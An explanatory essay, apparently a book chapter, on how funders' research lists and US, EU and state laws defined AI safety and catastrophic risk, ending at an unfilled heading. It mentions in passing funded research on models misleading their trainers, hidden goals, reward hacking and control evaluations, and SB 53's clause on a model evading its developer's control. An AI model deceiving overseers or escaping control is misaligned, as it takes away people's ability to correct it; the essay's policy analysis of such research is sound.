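In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extinction risks, ran the first large grant competition in AI safety, with $10 million from Elon Musk. Its topics came from a document of research priorities by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey, and the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark. They split the technical work into four parts: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (ensuring that a system that meets its specification does not do unwanted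 things), security against attackers, and control (people's ability to correct a system once it is running). They also listed economic research on jobs and legal questions such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. Nearly 300 teams applied, and that July the institute announced about $7 million for 37 projects.

The funder's list, which Russell co-wrote, cited an agenda that MIRI had finished only weeks earlier, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI then won $250,000 for a project with the same title, and Russell won a grant for work on value alignment. In little more than six months, MIRI's description of its own problem had become part of the funder's list and then the name of a grant. So few people worked on the subject that any competent list would have drawn on some of the likely applicants, so this is not evidence of favouritism.

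The National Science Foundation (NSF) followed in 2023 with a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF had worked with Amazon on its fairness programme, and this time its partner was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A "learning-enabled system" can be a warehouse robot or a chatbot, so applicants did not need any opinion about extinction. NSF excluded projects that would make systems safer only as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy. That rule partly prevents the relabelling that critics of the "AI accidents" proposal had predicted, because a researcher could not simply rename a project on accuracy. The first awards totalled $10.9 million.

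### Open Philanthropy's 21 areas

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy published a longer and more candid list of its own, *A Call for AI Safety Research*. It covered 21 research areas in five groups, which staff had drawn up with their technical advisers. They expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. A star marked the areas they were especially eager to fund. A dagger marked those where a proposal would face a high bar, and staff advised applicants with a choice to avoid these.

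| Group | What the research is about | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | Whether AI systems keep to their safety rules when testers try to break them | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Whether models mislead the people who train and assess them | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | What happens inside a model | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | Predicting behaviour without understanding every detail of a model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
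| Alternative approaches | Clearer thinking about risk, and entirely new plans | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Six of the eight stars are in the first two groups, which consist largely of experiments on language models. Both areas under "alternative approaches" have daggers. One is conceptual research, which includes asking "which research approaches show the most promise". A good answer could show that the other areas on the list were badly chosen. The other is new ways to align superintelligence, although the staff thought there was an "important and salient possibility" that no approach then under discussion would be enough.

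The high bar for theoretical proposals probably reflects how hard they are to judge, not a low opinion of the subject. An evaluator can check whether an experiment is feasible and whether the applicant has run similar ones, but can check little in a 300-word summary of a new theory of AI risk. Whatever the reason for the bar, a philosopher would have had a worse chance of funding than an experimenter with equally good ideas.

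Open Philanthropy admitted that its list of 21 areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not present it as a ranking of importance. Proposals outside those areas were eligible but had lower priority. The staff acknowledged several risks from advanced AI, but were especially interested in the possibility of a system accidentally developing goals that conflict with those of its developers and users.

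Some of the call's vocabulary comes from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that used a cleaning robot as its example. Reward hacking has its own research area, and scalable oversight is mentioned under a starred one. Negative side effects, safe exploration and discrimination have no area. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had set discrimination aside as a separate subject.

### What an applicant gains by using the funder's words

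Suppose a computer scientist has a method for looking inside hiring software and detecting when it rejects people because of their age. To apply under the 2025 call, she would first write a 300-word expression of interest. If she describes the project as research on discrimination, it fits none of the 21 areas, and she has to spend much of her 300 words explaining why it belongs. An evaluator would see the fit at once if she instead presented it as an application of "white-box techniques", a starred area that covers practical uses of methods for inspecting a model's internals.

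The staff aimed to reply within two weeks and to invite promising applicants to send research plans and a budget. They warned that they might ask people to connect their proposals to the dangers described in the call. Our computer scientist would then need to argue that her method could also reveal a language model's hidden goals, and the easiest way to make that convincing would be to test the method on such a model. Her method might hardly change, but her paper would no longer measure what happens to older job seekers.

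She would have good reasons to accept the change. Grants ran from $50,000 to $5 million, and small ones might need only a short video call after the written stage. The form also stayed open for three extra months for people whom the staff had told to "revise and resubmit", according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the updated page for the same call. Open Philanthropy had changed its name to Coefficient Giving later that year.

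Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, made this kind of revision a formal stage of its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000. Shortlisted applicants typically spend four to six weeks reworking their proposals with a Research Sponsor from the institute's staff. This probably produces better projects, but it also means that a funder's employee helps write the research question before the funder decides whether to support the work. The institute asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". If that were true of the winners, it would show that the fund had caused their work, but every applicant has a reason to claim it and the institute can hardly check.

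Coefficient Giving's separate *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covered research on laws and policy. It named six subjects, including law, international agreements and the policies of AI companies, and excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". A study of how to audit AI companies for catastrophic risk could have qualified under that rule, but a study of New York's hiring audits would not have. The staff told applicants that familiarity with the funder's general outlook would probably improve their odds and suggested some reading, but said they expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of the staff.

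Two details of the governance call make the choice of words more important than it looks. With the applicant's permission, the staff could share a proposal with more than 20 other philanthropists, so an application written in one funder's terms might reach most of the likely donors. The staff also did not plan to give feedback on most expressions of interest, so a rejected applicant would not know whether the topic or the proposal was at fault, and might reasonably change the topic next time.

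### How funded work leads to the next list

Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, did much to establish "control evaluations", one of the starred areas in the 2025 technical call. The call cites a paper led by one of them, Ryan Greenblatt. Redwood was then among the recipients of funding under the call. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Coefficient Giving's grants, lists $1.1 million for Redwood to collaborate with outside researchers on projects related to the call.

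New papers give evaluators something to read and produce experts who can serve as advisers, so they can strengthen a topic's place on a funder's list without anybody intending it. Open Philanthropy had said that its list leaned towards what its evaluators knew. A harm that few people have studied lacks this advantage, and may be missing from the list either because it is unimportant or because nobody on the staff knows enough to describe it.

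But evaluators can also use a list to push against crowding. In one of the 21 areas, on finding out which features of the world a model represents internally, Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to "sparse autoencoders", the technique most researchers were already using. The awards, sorted by area, would be better evidence than the call of which tendency was stronger.

Prizes can fix a topic more tightly than grants because the sponsor defines what a winning entry has to do. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would greatly change its estimates of how soon advanced AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The prize was unusually open to disagreement, since a critic could win by showing that the fund had overestimated the danger, but it was less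 open to someone who thought the fund was asking the wrong questions. FTX went bankrupt two months later and the fund dissolved.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call also pointed readers to SafeBench, a competition run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety to develop new safety benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard test that gives each model a score. Funding one pays for turning a safety concern into something researchers can measure, and later researchers can cite the scores as a reason to fund more work on whatever the benchmark measures.

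Competitions also bring in new people. A student might join a university reading group, get career advice from people in the field, enter a contest and then apply for a grant, picking up the same vocabulary each time. Unlike the computer scientist with the hiring software, that student would not need to translate a project into the funder's terms. A researcher in employment law or public health would have to learn those terms first, and might never hear of the call.

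### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

Real scientists seem more reluctant to change topics than the computer scientist in the example, who did so easily. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets money aside for particular subjects and invites applications. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the Harvard economist Kyle Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction.

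Myers compared the wording of each call for proposals with the summaries of a scientist's earlier papers, treating shared terms as a sign of similar science. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on this similarity and on the money available, taking into account that scientists also consider how many others will compete.

Scientists' similarity to a call's topic had far more effect than money on whether they applied. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Even scientists at the 80th percentile, who are closer to the topic than most, were not very likely to apply.

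The best-known figure comes from an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation of similarity took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a rise from about $330,000 to about $1.3 million. Myers described this change in direction as qualitatively small. The abstract of the published version has no figure, only the phrase "a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

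A commentary on the draft by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, illustrates how far a researcher might shift. A vaccine researcher might switch to a different virus but keep the same laboratory animal and general approach. The commentary also reports that many researchers returned to their main interests when the grant ended. If so, a single round of grants can fund some papers on a subject without creating a group of researchers who will keep studying it.

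Myers and Tham (2023) reached a related conclusion by asking academic researchers about hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. A grant's design seemed to affect who would apply more than how the winners would do their research. Their survey was not about lists of topics, but together the two findings suggest that a call mostly selects people who already work near the listed topics and leads relatively few others to switch to them.

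AI researchers may be easier to draw into new subjects. A biologist who changes subject may need to breed new mice, while a computer scientist can use language models to study many different problems. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they had seen many researchers switch into safety and do good work, and they invited people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics. These are impressions from a funder with an interest in attracting applicants, but the NIH figures are still unlikely to carry over exactly. They probably fit better for researchers moving to AI from economics or hospital management, who would have to learn new methods as well as a new subject.

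One of Myers's results favours lists. The scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, and Myers thought this might more than offset the extra cost of directing them.

### Alignment and "systemic safety" in Britain

The AI Security Institute has run grant programmes on two different parts of AI safety. Its Systemic AI Safety grants, which opened in October 2024, were for research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, power grids and financial markets. The Alignment Project, which it launched in summer 2025, is for research on getting advanced AI systems to act as people intend.

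| | Systemic AI Safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £4 million for the first phase, £8.5 million earmarked in all | £15 million at the opening, over £27 million after the first awards |
| Projects | 20 | About 60 |
| Largest normal grant | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Funders | UK public bodies | Governments, companies, charities and investors |
| Later rounds | Planned at the outset | Promised for summer 2026, then put off |

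The systemic AI safety programme came closer than most calls to inviting research on structural harm. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* said the institute had so far focused on how AI models could be misused or cause accidental harm, but that the risks also depend on "the systems and infrastructure in which they operate". In the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, staff called this an emerging area and wanted to map its research priorities. They were partly asking applicants to supply a list of those priorities, whereas alignment researchers had been publishing such lists for a decade.

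The government planned to expand the programme. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the first £4 million would pay for about 20 projects, and that later phases would bring the total to £8.5 million. *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from Cambridge University's data science centre C2D3, described the first grants as 12-month seed funding, with "more substantial awards" to follow. By September 2025 the AI Security Institute listed 20 projects under way, a closed application window and no second round. It called the programme the first grant scheme it had delivered.

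By Myers's estimates, £200,000 for one year is too little to move an established researcher very far. It would more likely fund work they were already close to doing. Anyone who did change direction would have had to find another funder within months or return to their old subject. The programme may have worked well as a pilot, but building a new field would have required the later rounds.

The Alignment Project, by contrast, grew. It had £15 million when applications opened, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI, further support from Microsoft and others, and the first awards to 60 projects in eight countries. The average is about £450,000 per project, more than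 twice the average for the systemic grants.

The word "alignment" was broad enough that a government that wanted growth, companies that wanted reliable products and charities worried about extinction could all put money into the same fund. In the February announcement, it meant getting systems to act "as we intend them to" without harmful behaviour, which covers an AI company's ordinary product work as well as protection against catastrophe. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and presented alignment research as a way to overcome it. AI companies may be less willing to fund research on systemic risk, since it might conclude that a hospital or bank should buy less AI. But this is a guess about their motives, and nothing in the announcements indicates that OpenAI or Microsoft had a chance to support the systemic grants and declined.

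The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the names. The systemic grants were the institute's first attempt and were open to UK-based organisations, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, whereas the Alignment Project recruited funders and researchers internationally from the start. The institute also changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" between opening the two programmes.

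Even alignment research did not get its next funding round on time. The government had promised one for the summer of 2026, but by August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as "unlikely" that year. The institute still expected to run other grant programmes for academics.

### Why funders use lists, and what critics object to

A funder's simplest defence of using categories is that somebody has to read the applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes funding held up because only a "tiny number" of advisers can find and assess projects. It estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Recruiters have a reason to make the job sound important, but if the estimate is even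 roughly right, one new employee might direct about as much as the entire technical call of 2025 was expected to spend. Evaluators responsible for that much money need a quick way to decide which applications to read closely.

Lists also save applicants' time. A researcher who sees a dagger can drop the idea after reading one paragraph instead of writing a full proposal that the staff were unlikely to accept. The funder would have the same preference even if it didn't publish it. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, the post that launched the 2025 call, described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether their projects fitted.

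Lists may also help to start a field. Open Philanthropy reviewed earlier attempts and found that calls for proposals, along with workshops, fellowships and professorships, often helped young academic fields grow. Its staff recognised that fields also grow for outside reasons, such as a change in world politics. Someone who surveys successful fields may therefore give funders too much credit.

Critics worry about who chooses the research areas in a call. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. An academic economist who thinks a funder has misunderstood labour markets can publish the criticism without that funder's approval, but would find it hard to get funding for the work through a call that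 has no area for labour markets and a high bar for conceptual research.

Both sides have a point, and a funder could answer the objection without getting rid of lists. It could reserve a fixed share of each call's budget for proposals outside the listed areas and have people from other fields judge them. That would cost money, and some of the projects would be poor. Accepting "exceptional" proposals in principle is cheaper, but it leaves the decision with the evaluators whose limited knowledge produced the gap.

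Coefficient Giving has since moved towards choosing projects itself. It closed the governance call in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) promised "more proactive and ambitious grantmaking". *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* then announced a $160 million grant, four times the planned budget of the 2025 technical call, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK institute.

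Coefficient Giving still uses open calls. Its Project Tailwind invites founders to build institutions around safety problems that "no one owns", which at least in principle leaves more room for harms that nobody has yet listed. Outsiders have less influence over the large direct grants. A researcher could read the 21 areas listed in 2025 and object to what was missing, but when a funder privately approaches a team it trusts, other researchers have nothing to object to until the money has gone out.

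## How named risks entered law

A funder can define a category loosely and let its staff decide which applications fit. Legislators have to be more precise, because companies and courts must be able to check whether a law applies. When legislators took up dangerous AI, they had to decide which models to regulate and which harms to count. American lawmakers chose the models using a numerical threshold that researchers had suggested, and they defined harm narrowly, to cover disasters but not harms that accumulate one person at a time.

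### From "frontier AI" to a number

"Frontier AI" became a policy term in 2023. That July, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and more than 20 co-authors, some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They used the term for highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. That definition is hard to use as a legal boundary because a developer may not learn what a model can do until after building it. An appendix offered a cruder definition that covered any general model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, for example 10²⁶ operations.

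In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed at a British summit to the Bletchley Declaration, which identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI. It described the frontier as general models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so a model drops out once better ones overtake it. This loose description did little harm because the declaration imposed no duties on companies. But two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state bills had used the same threshold.

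An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every weight (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a fragment of text) that the model learns from. A model with 300 billion weights and 45 trillion tokens of training text would need

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (4.5 × 10¹³) = 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just under the line. California's law also counts later training. If the developer spent another 3 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers, the total would be 1.11 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

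A developer can do this calculation before training begins, which California's legislature evidently valued. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a state department to recommend updates to the thresholds every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell early that they are covered, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A computation threshold does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders can usually only estimate the size of a private company's training run.

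Training compute is also a weak measure of a model's danger. The legislature conceded in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and might need a further law. And no one can tell from training compute whether a model is being used by a hospital or a lonely teenager.

### "Catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk"

California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed the milder SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

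Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
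- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from software combinations in which the model played no material part. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

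The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of it, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. They replaced much of the text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and drops the ban on release. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

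The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market. The effect can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on them. In Britain's systemic safety grants, "systemic" referred to the effects of AI's spread through society, whereas the EU category starts from the power of individual models.

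| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Amount of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | No figure |
| Single incident required | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵; the Commission can designate others |
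| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Every provider of such a model |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments for new models | Same, plus register and help pay for the regulator | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
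| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the penalty clauses cover only large developers.

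The EU definition is so broad that a company could hardly comply with it without guidance. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide that the European Commission published in July 2025, names four risks that companies following it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The first three are close to California's list. The Code is broader than SB 53 because companies must also look for other systemic risks.

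The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act added the ban on nudification apps and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, until December 2027 at the earliest. The rules for general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year, and the Commission's power to fine their developers was due to begin that August. So the EU has delayed its rules on discrimination, the older worry, while those on the most powerful models have gone ahead. This is probably partly because a great many companies use hiring software and only a few build such models.

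Other US states have copied California's definition. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its definition is virtually identical to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the law also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, uses nearly the same wording. Copying makes compliance easier for companies that operate across the country, but anything California's drafters left out is now missing in three states and may soon be missing from federal law.

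### Sixty deaths in a year

Suppose a chatbot runs on a frontier model whose developer has revenue of several billion dollars. Over twelve months, 60 American users, seven of them Californians, die by suicide after long conversations in which the chatbot encouraged them. The deaths occur in different towns and weeks.

The total is above SB 53's threshold of 50, but the law counts only harm from a single incident, and this looks like 60 incidents. The statute does not define "incident" on its own, so a lawyer might argue that releasing a faulty update to every user on the same day was a single incident.

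Even if a court agreed, the case would probably fail because of what the chatbot did. It did not help anyone make a weapon. Encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, but it is separate from murder and not on SB 53's list. It would also be hard to argue that the chatbot evaded control if it was answering users much as its training had led it to. Deleting the words about a single incident would therefore not bring these deaths within the definition.

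SB 53 has a second category, the "critical safety incident", which can require a report after one death, but only if the death results from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to the model's weights. Even if the deaths qualified, the families would get nothing from SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, is a much better fit. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025 (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025), two weeks after SB 53. The law covers anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that can meet social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, with exemptions for some products, such as customer service bots. It has no threshold for computation, revenue or deaths. A company must maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, or it may not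 let its chatbot talk to users. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line (a California State Assembly analysis restates this duty).

If the company had no such protocol, a bereaved family might have a case. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists damages, court orders and lawyers' fees among the remedies. According to the law firm ZwillGen, damages are the greater of the actual loss or $1,000 per violation. The family would have to show that the missing protocol caused the harm. If the company had a reasonable protocol and it failed, the company might not have violated the law. The law protects only users in California, so it would cover seven of the 60 deaths.

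"Companion chatbot" covers the case because lawmakers defined it by a product and its users, whereas "catastrophic risk" depends on the size and type of an event. The newer category also has gaps. If the 60 users had instead died after following the chatbot's bad advice about mixing medicines, SB 243's suicide protocol would be irrelevant and SB 53 would still not apply, so the families would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

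Official figures might not reveal the pattern either. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). The law does not require them to count deaths, and a high number of referrals could mean either that a company detects desperate users very well or that it has a great many of them.

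The wording of the EU's category is more promising, because it requires no single incident and includes damage to public health. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also includes one person's death. But the company would have to accept that the danger came from its model's high-impact capabilities. The Code's entry on manipulation will not settle that, since it mainly covers attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers.

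### Which state laws Congress might override

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law. The Trump administration has tried to remove state AI laws without waiting for Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 an executive order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. By late November no federal statute had displaced SB 53 or similar state laws.

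Political pressure can stop a state bill without a statute, though. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Republican-sponsored frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter opposing it.

The bills in Congress would use the categories to decide which state laws survive. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years but kept those on models already in use. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override the three frontier laws but not laws on companion bots. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

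In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override only state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would preserve laws that protect minors and laws on how companies deploy AI, so SB 243 would probably survive. A court might still treat rules for the chatbot as rules for the developer, because the same company often builds the model and runs the chatbot.

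LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan's revised plan of 19 November would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. That could preserve Illinois's audits, depending on who decides what "more protective" means.

### Whether "safety" narrows the remedies

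Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, expected something like this before any of these laws existed. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, accepted that the phrase was good politics. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris was using it for everything from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. But Chen worried that once a harm counts as a safety problem, the natural responses are standards, audits and reports. People who object to constant surveillance at work, or to companies taking their data, can then ask for a safer system but have trouble asking whether it should exist.

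Chen cites a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and described this as a right to safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, the phrase made lawful violence look acceptable by contrast. Reformers modernised the police and checked whether officers followed procedure, and prisons continued to grow.

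The frontier laws fit Chen's prediction quite well. They mostly require documents, and none restricts data collection or gives workers a say. The federal bills moved in the same direction. The June draft had a workforce part that would have required disclosure when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs, but Trahan's summary of the July bill includes nothing similar. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* describes the narrower scope as a "targeted approach".

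Other evidence goes against Chen. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which is a far stronger remedy than an audit. SB 243 is also a safety law, and it lets injured people sue. No one can say what opponents of workplace surveillance would have won if politicians had chosen a different word, since they may have lacked the votes anyway.

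Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, denies that "safety" has a single meaning that could narrow the range of harms covered. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights listed "safe and effective systems" as its first principle and included discrimination among the harms to prevent. California's SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and huge financial losses. Wang points out that a model could pass either test and fail the other. Neither document became binding law, since the Blueprint was only guidance and SB 1047 never took effect. But California now has two safety laws, SB 53 and SB 243, and a company can comply with one while breaking the other.

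Wang calls AI safety a boundary object, a concept that different groups share but interpret differently, like "California" at the Berkeley zoology museum. Biden's executive order is a fair example, because it gave agencies jobs ranging from civil rights to biosecurity under one heading. Wang finds this looseness useful because it lets people argue over whose safety a law protects. Harris did so at the time of the summit when she asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman in them. A statute leaves much less room for this argument because it chooses a definition.

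Defenders of narrow definitions reply that the laws would not have passed without them. SB 53's history offers some support. Late amendments narrowed several definitions, added the exemptions, and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Colorado took on a broader problem in 2024 with an AI Act about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The act faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice.

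Lighter duties seem to explain why the California and New York bills became law better than narrow definitions do. The vetoed SB 1047 was narrow too. It covered only very large models and dealt with mass-casualty events, and Newsom wrote in his veto message that concentrating on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Part of its definition of catastrophic risk had even widened. An earlier version required more than 100 deaths, according to another California State Assembly analysis, whereas the final one requires 50 deaths or serious injuries. But New York's bill lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, and California settled for requiring companies to publish and follow their own safety plans.

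A stronger argument for narrow definitions is that they are easier to enforce. Under New York City's hiring law, outsiders could not tell which employers had to get an audit. The RAISE Act partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to register and the state to publish the list. Anyone can then see whether a listed company has posted its safety framework. It will be much harder to show that a company wrongly decided that a risk was not "foreseeable and material".

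## How names were used to narrow remits and cancel grants

A shared research term makes grants easy to find. A programme officer can search a database for "misinformation" to see what a funder already supports, and a politician who wants to stop the work can run the same search. In 2025 American officials cancelled grants partly because of words in their titles and summaries, and told other researchers to remove such words. The British and American governments also renamed their AI safety institutes that year and dropped some subjects from the institutes' work.

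### "Misinformation" as a category

In 2017 Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote *Information Disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe that sorted harmful information into three types. Misinformation is false information shared by someone who means no harm. Disinformation is false information spread by someone who knows it is false and wants to do damage. Malinformation is true information used to hurt someone, for example by publishing their private messages. Wardle and Derakhshan avoided the term "fake news" partly because politicians had started using it to attack news coverage they disliked.

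Researchers mostly adopted the term "misinformation". Bainbridge (2025), in *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation*, searched the agency's grant summaries and found 263 with "misinformation" and 73 with "disinformation", including 22 with both. None used "malinformation". Researchers probably favored "misinformation" because they can often check whether a post is false but can rarely find out what its author intended.

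The word "misinformation" covered very different projects. The psychologist Lisa Fazio studied how repeating a lie makes people believe it. Engineers used the word for software that detects faked videos. *I oversaw rigorous review of NSF-funded research on misinformation*, an essay by a former programme director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), describes one grant on what social media influencers told pregnant women about a new vaccine and another on how farmers and foresters respond to scientific advice.

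Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* counted 419 NSF grants from 2015 to 2024 that used "misinformation" or "disinformation", up from 50 in the previous decade. NSF awarded 174 of them during Donald Trump's first presidency and 207 under Joe Biden, so the subject did not begin as a Democratic project. Indicator acknowledges that some of the growth may reflect those words becoming more fashionable.

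NSF also created a programme for this kind of work under a milder name, "Trust & Authenticity in Communications Systems". Its call for proposals, NSF (2021), invited research aimed at increasing citizens' trust in public information about subjects such as health and climate. Teams could get up to $750,000 for the first year, and successful ones up to $5 million for two more. NSF chose 12 teams, seven of which had "misinformation" or "disinformation" in their project titles. A team called "Co-designing for Trust" did not, but when it won $5 million in 2022, the University of Washington Information School's *‘Co-Designing for Trust’ team receives NSF Convergence Accelerator Phase 2 funding* (2022) described its work as reducing the effects of misinformation.

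### The charge of censorship

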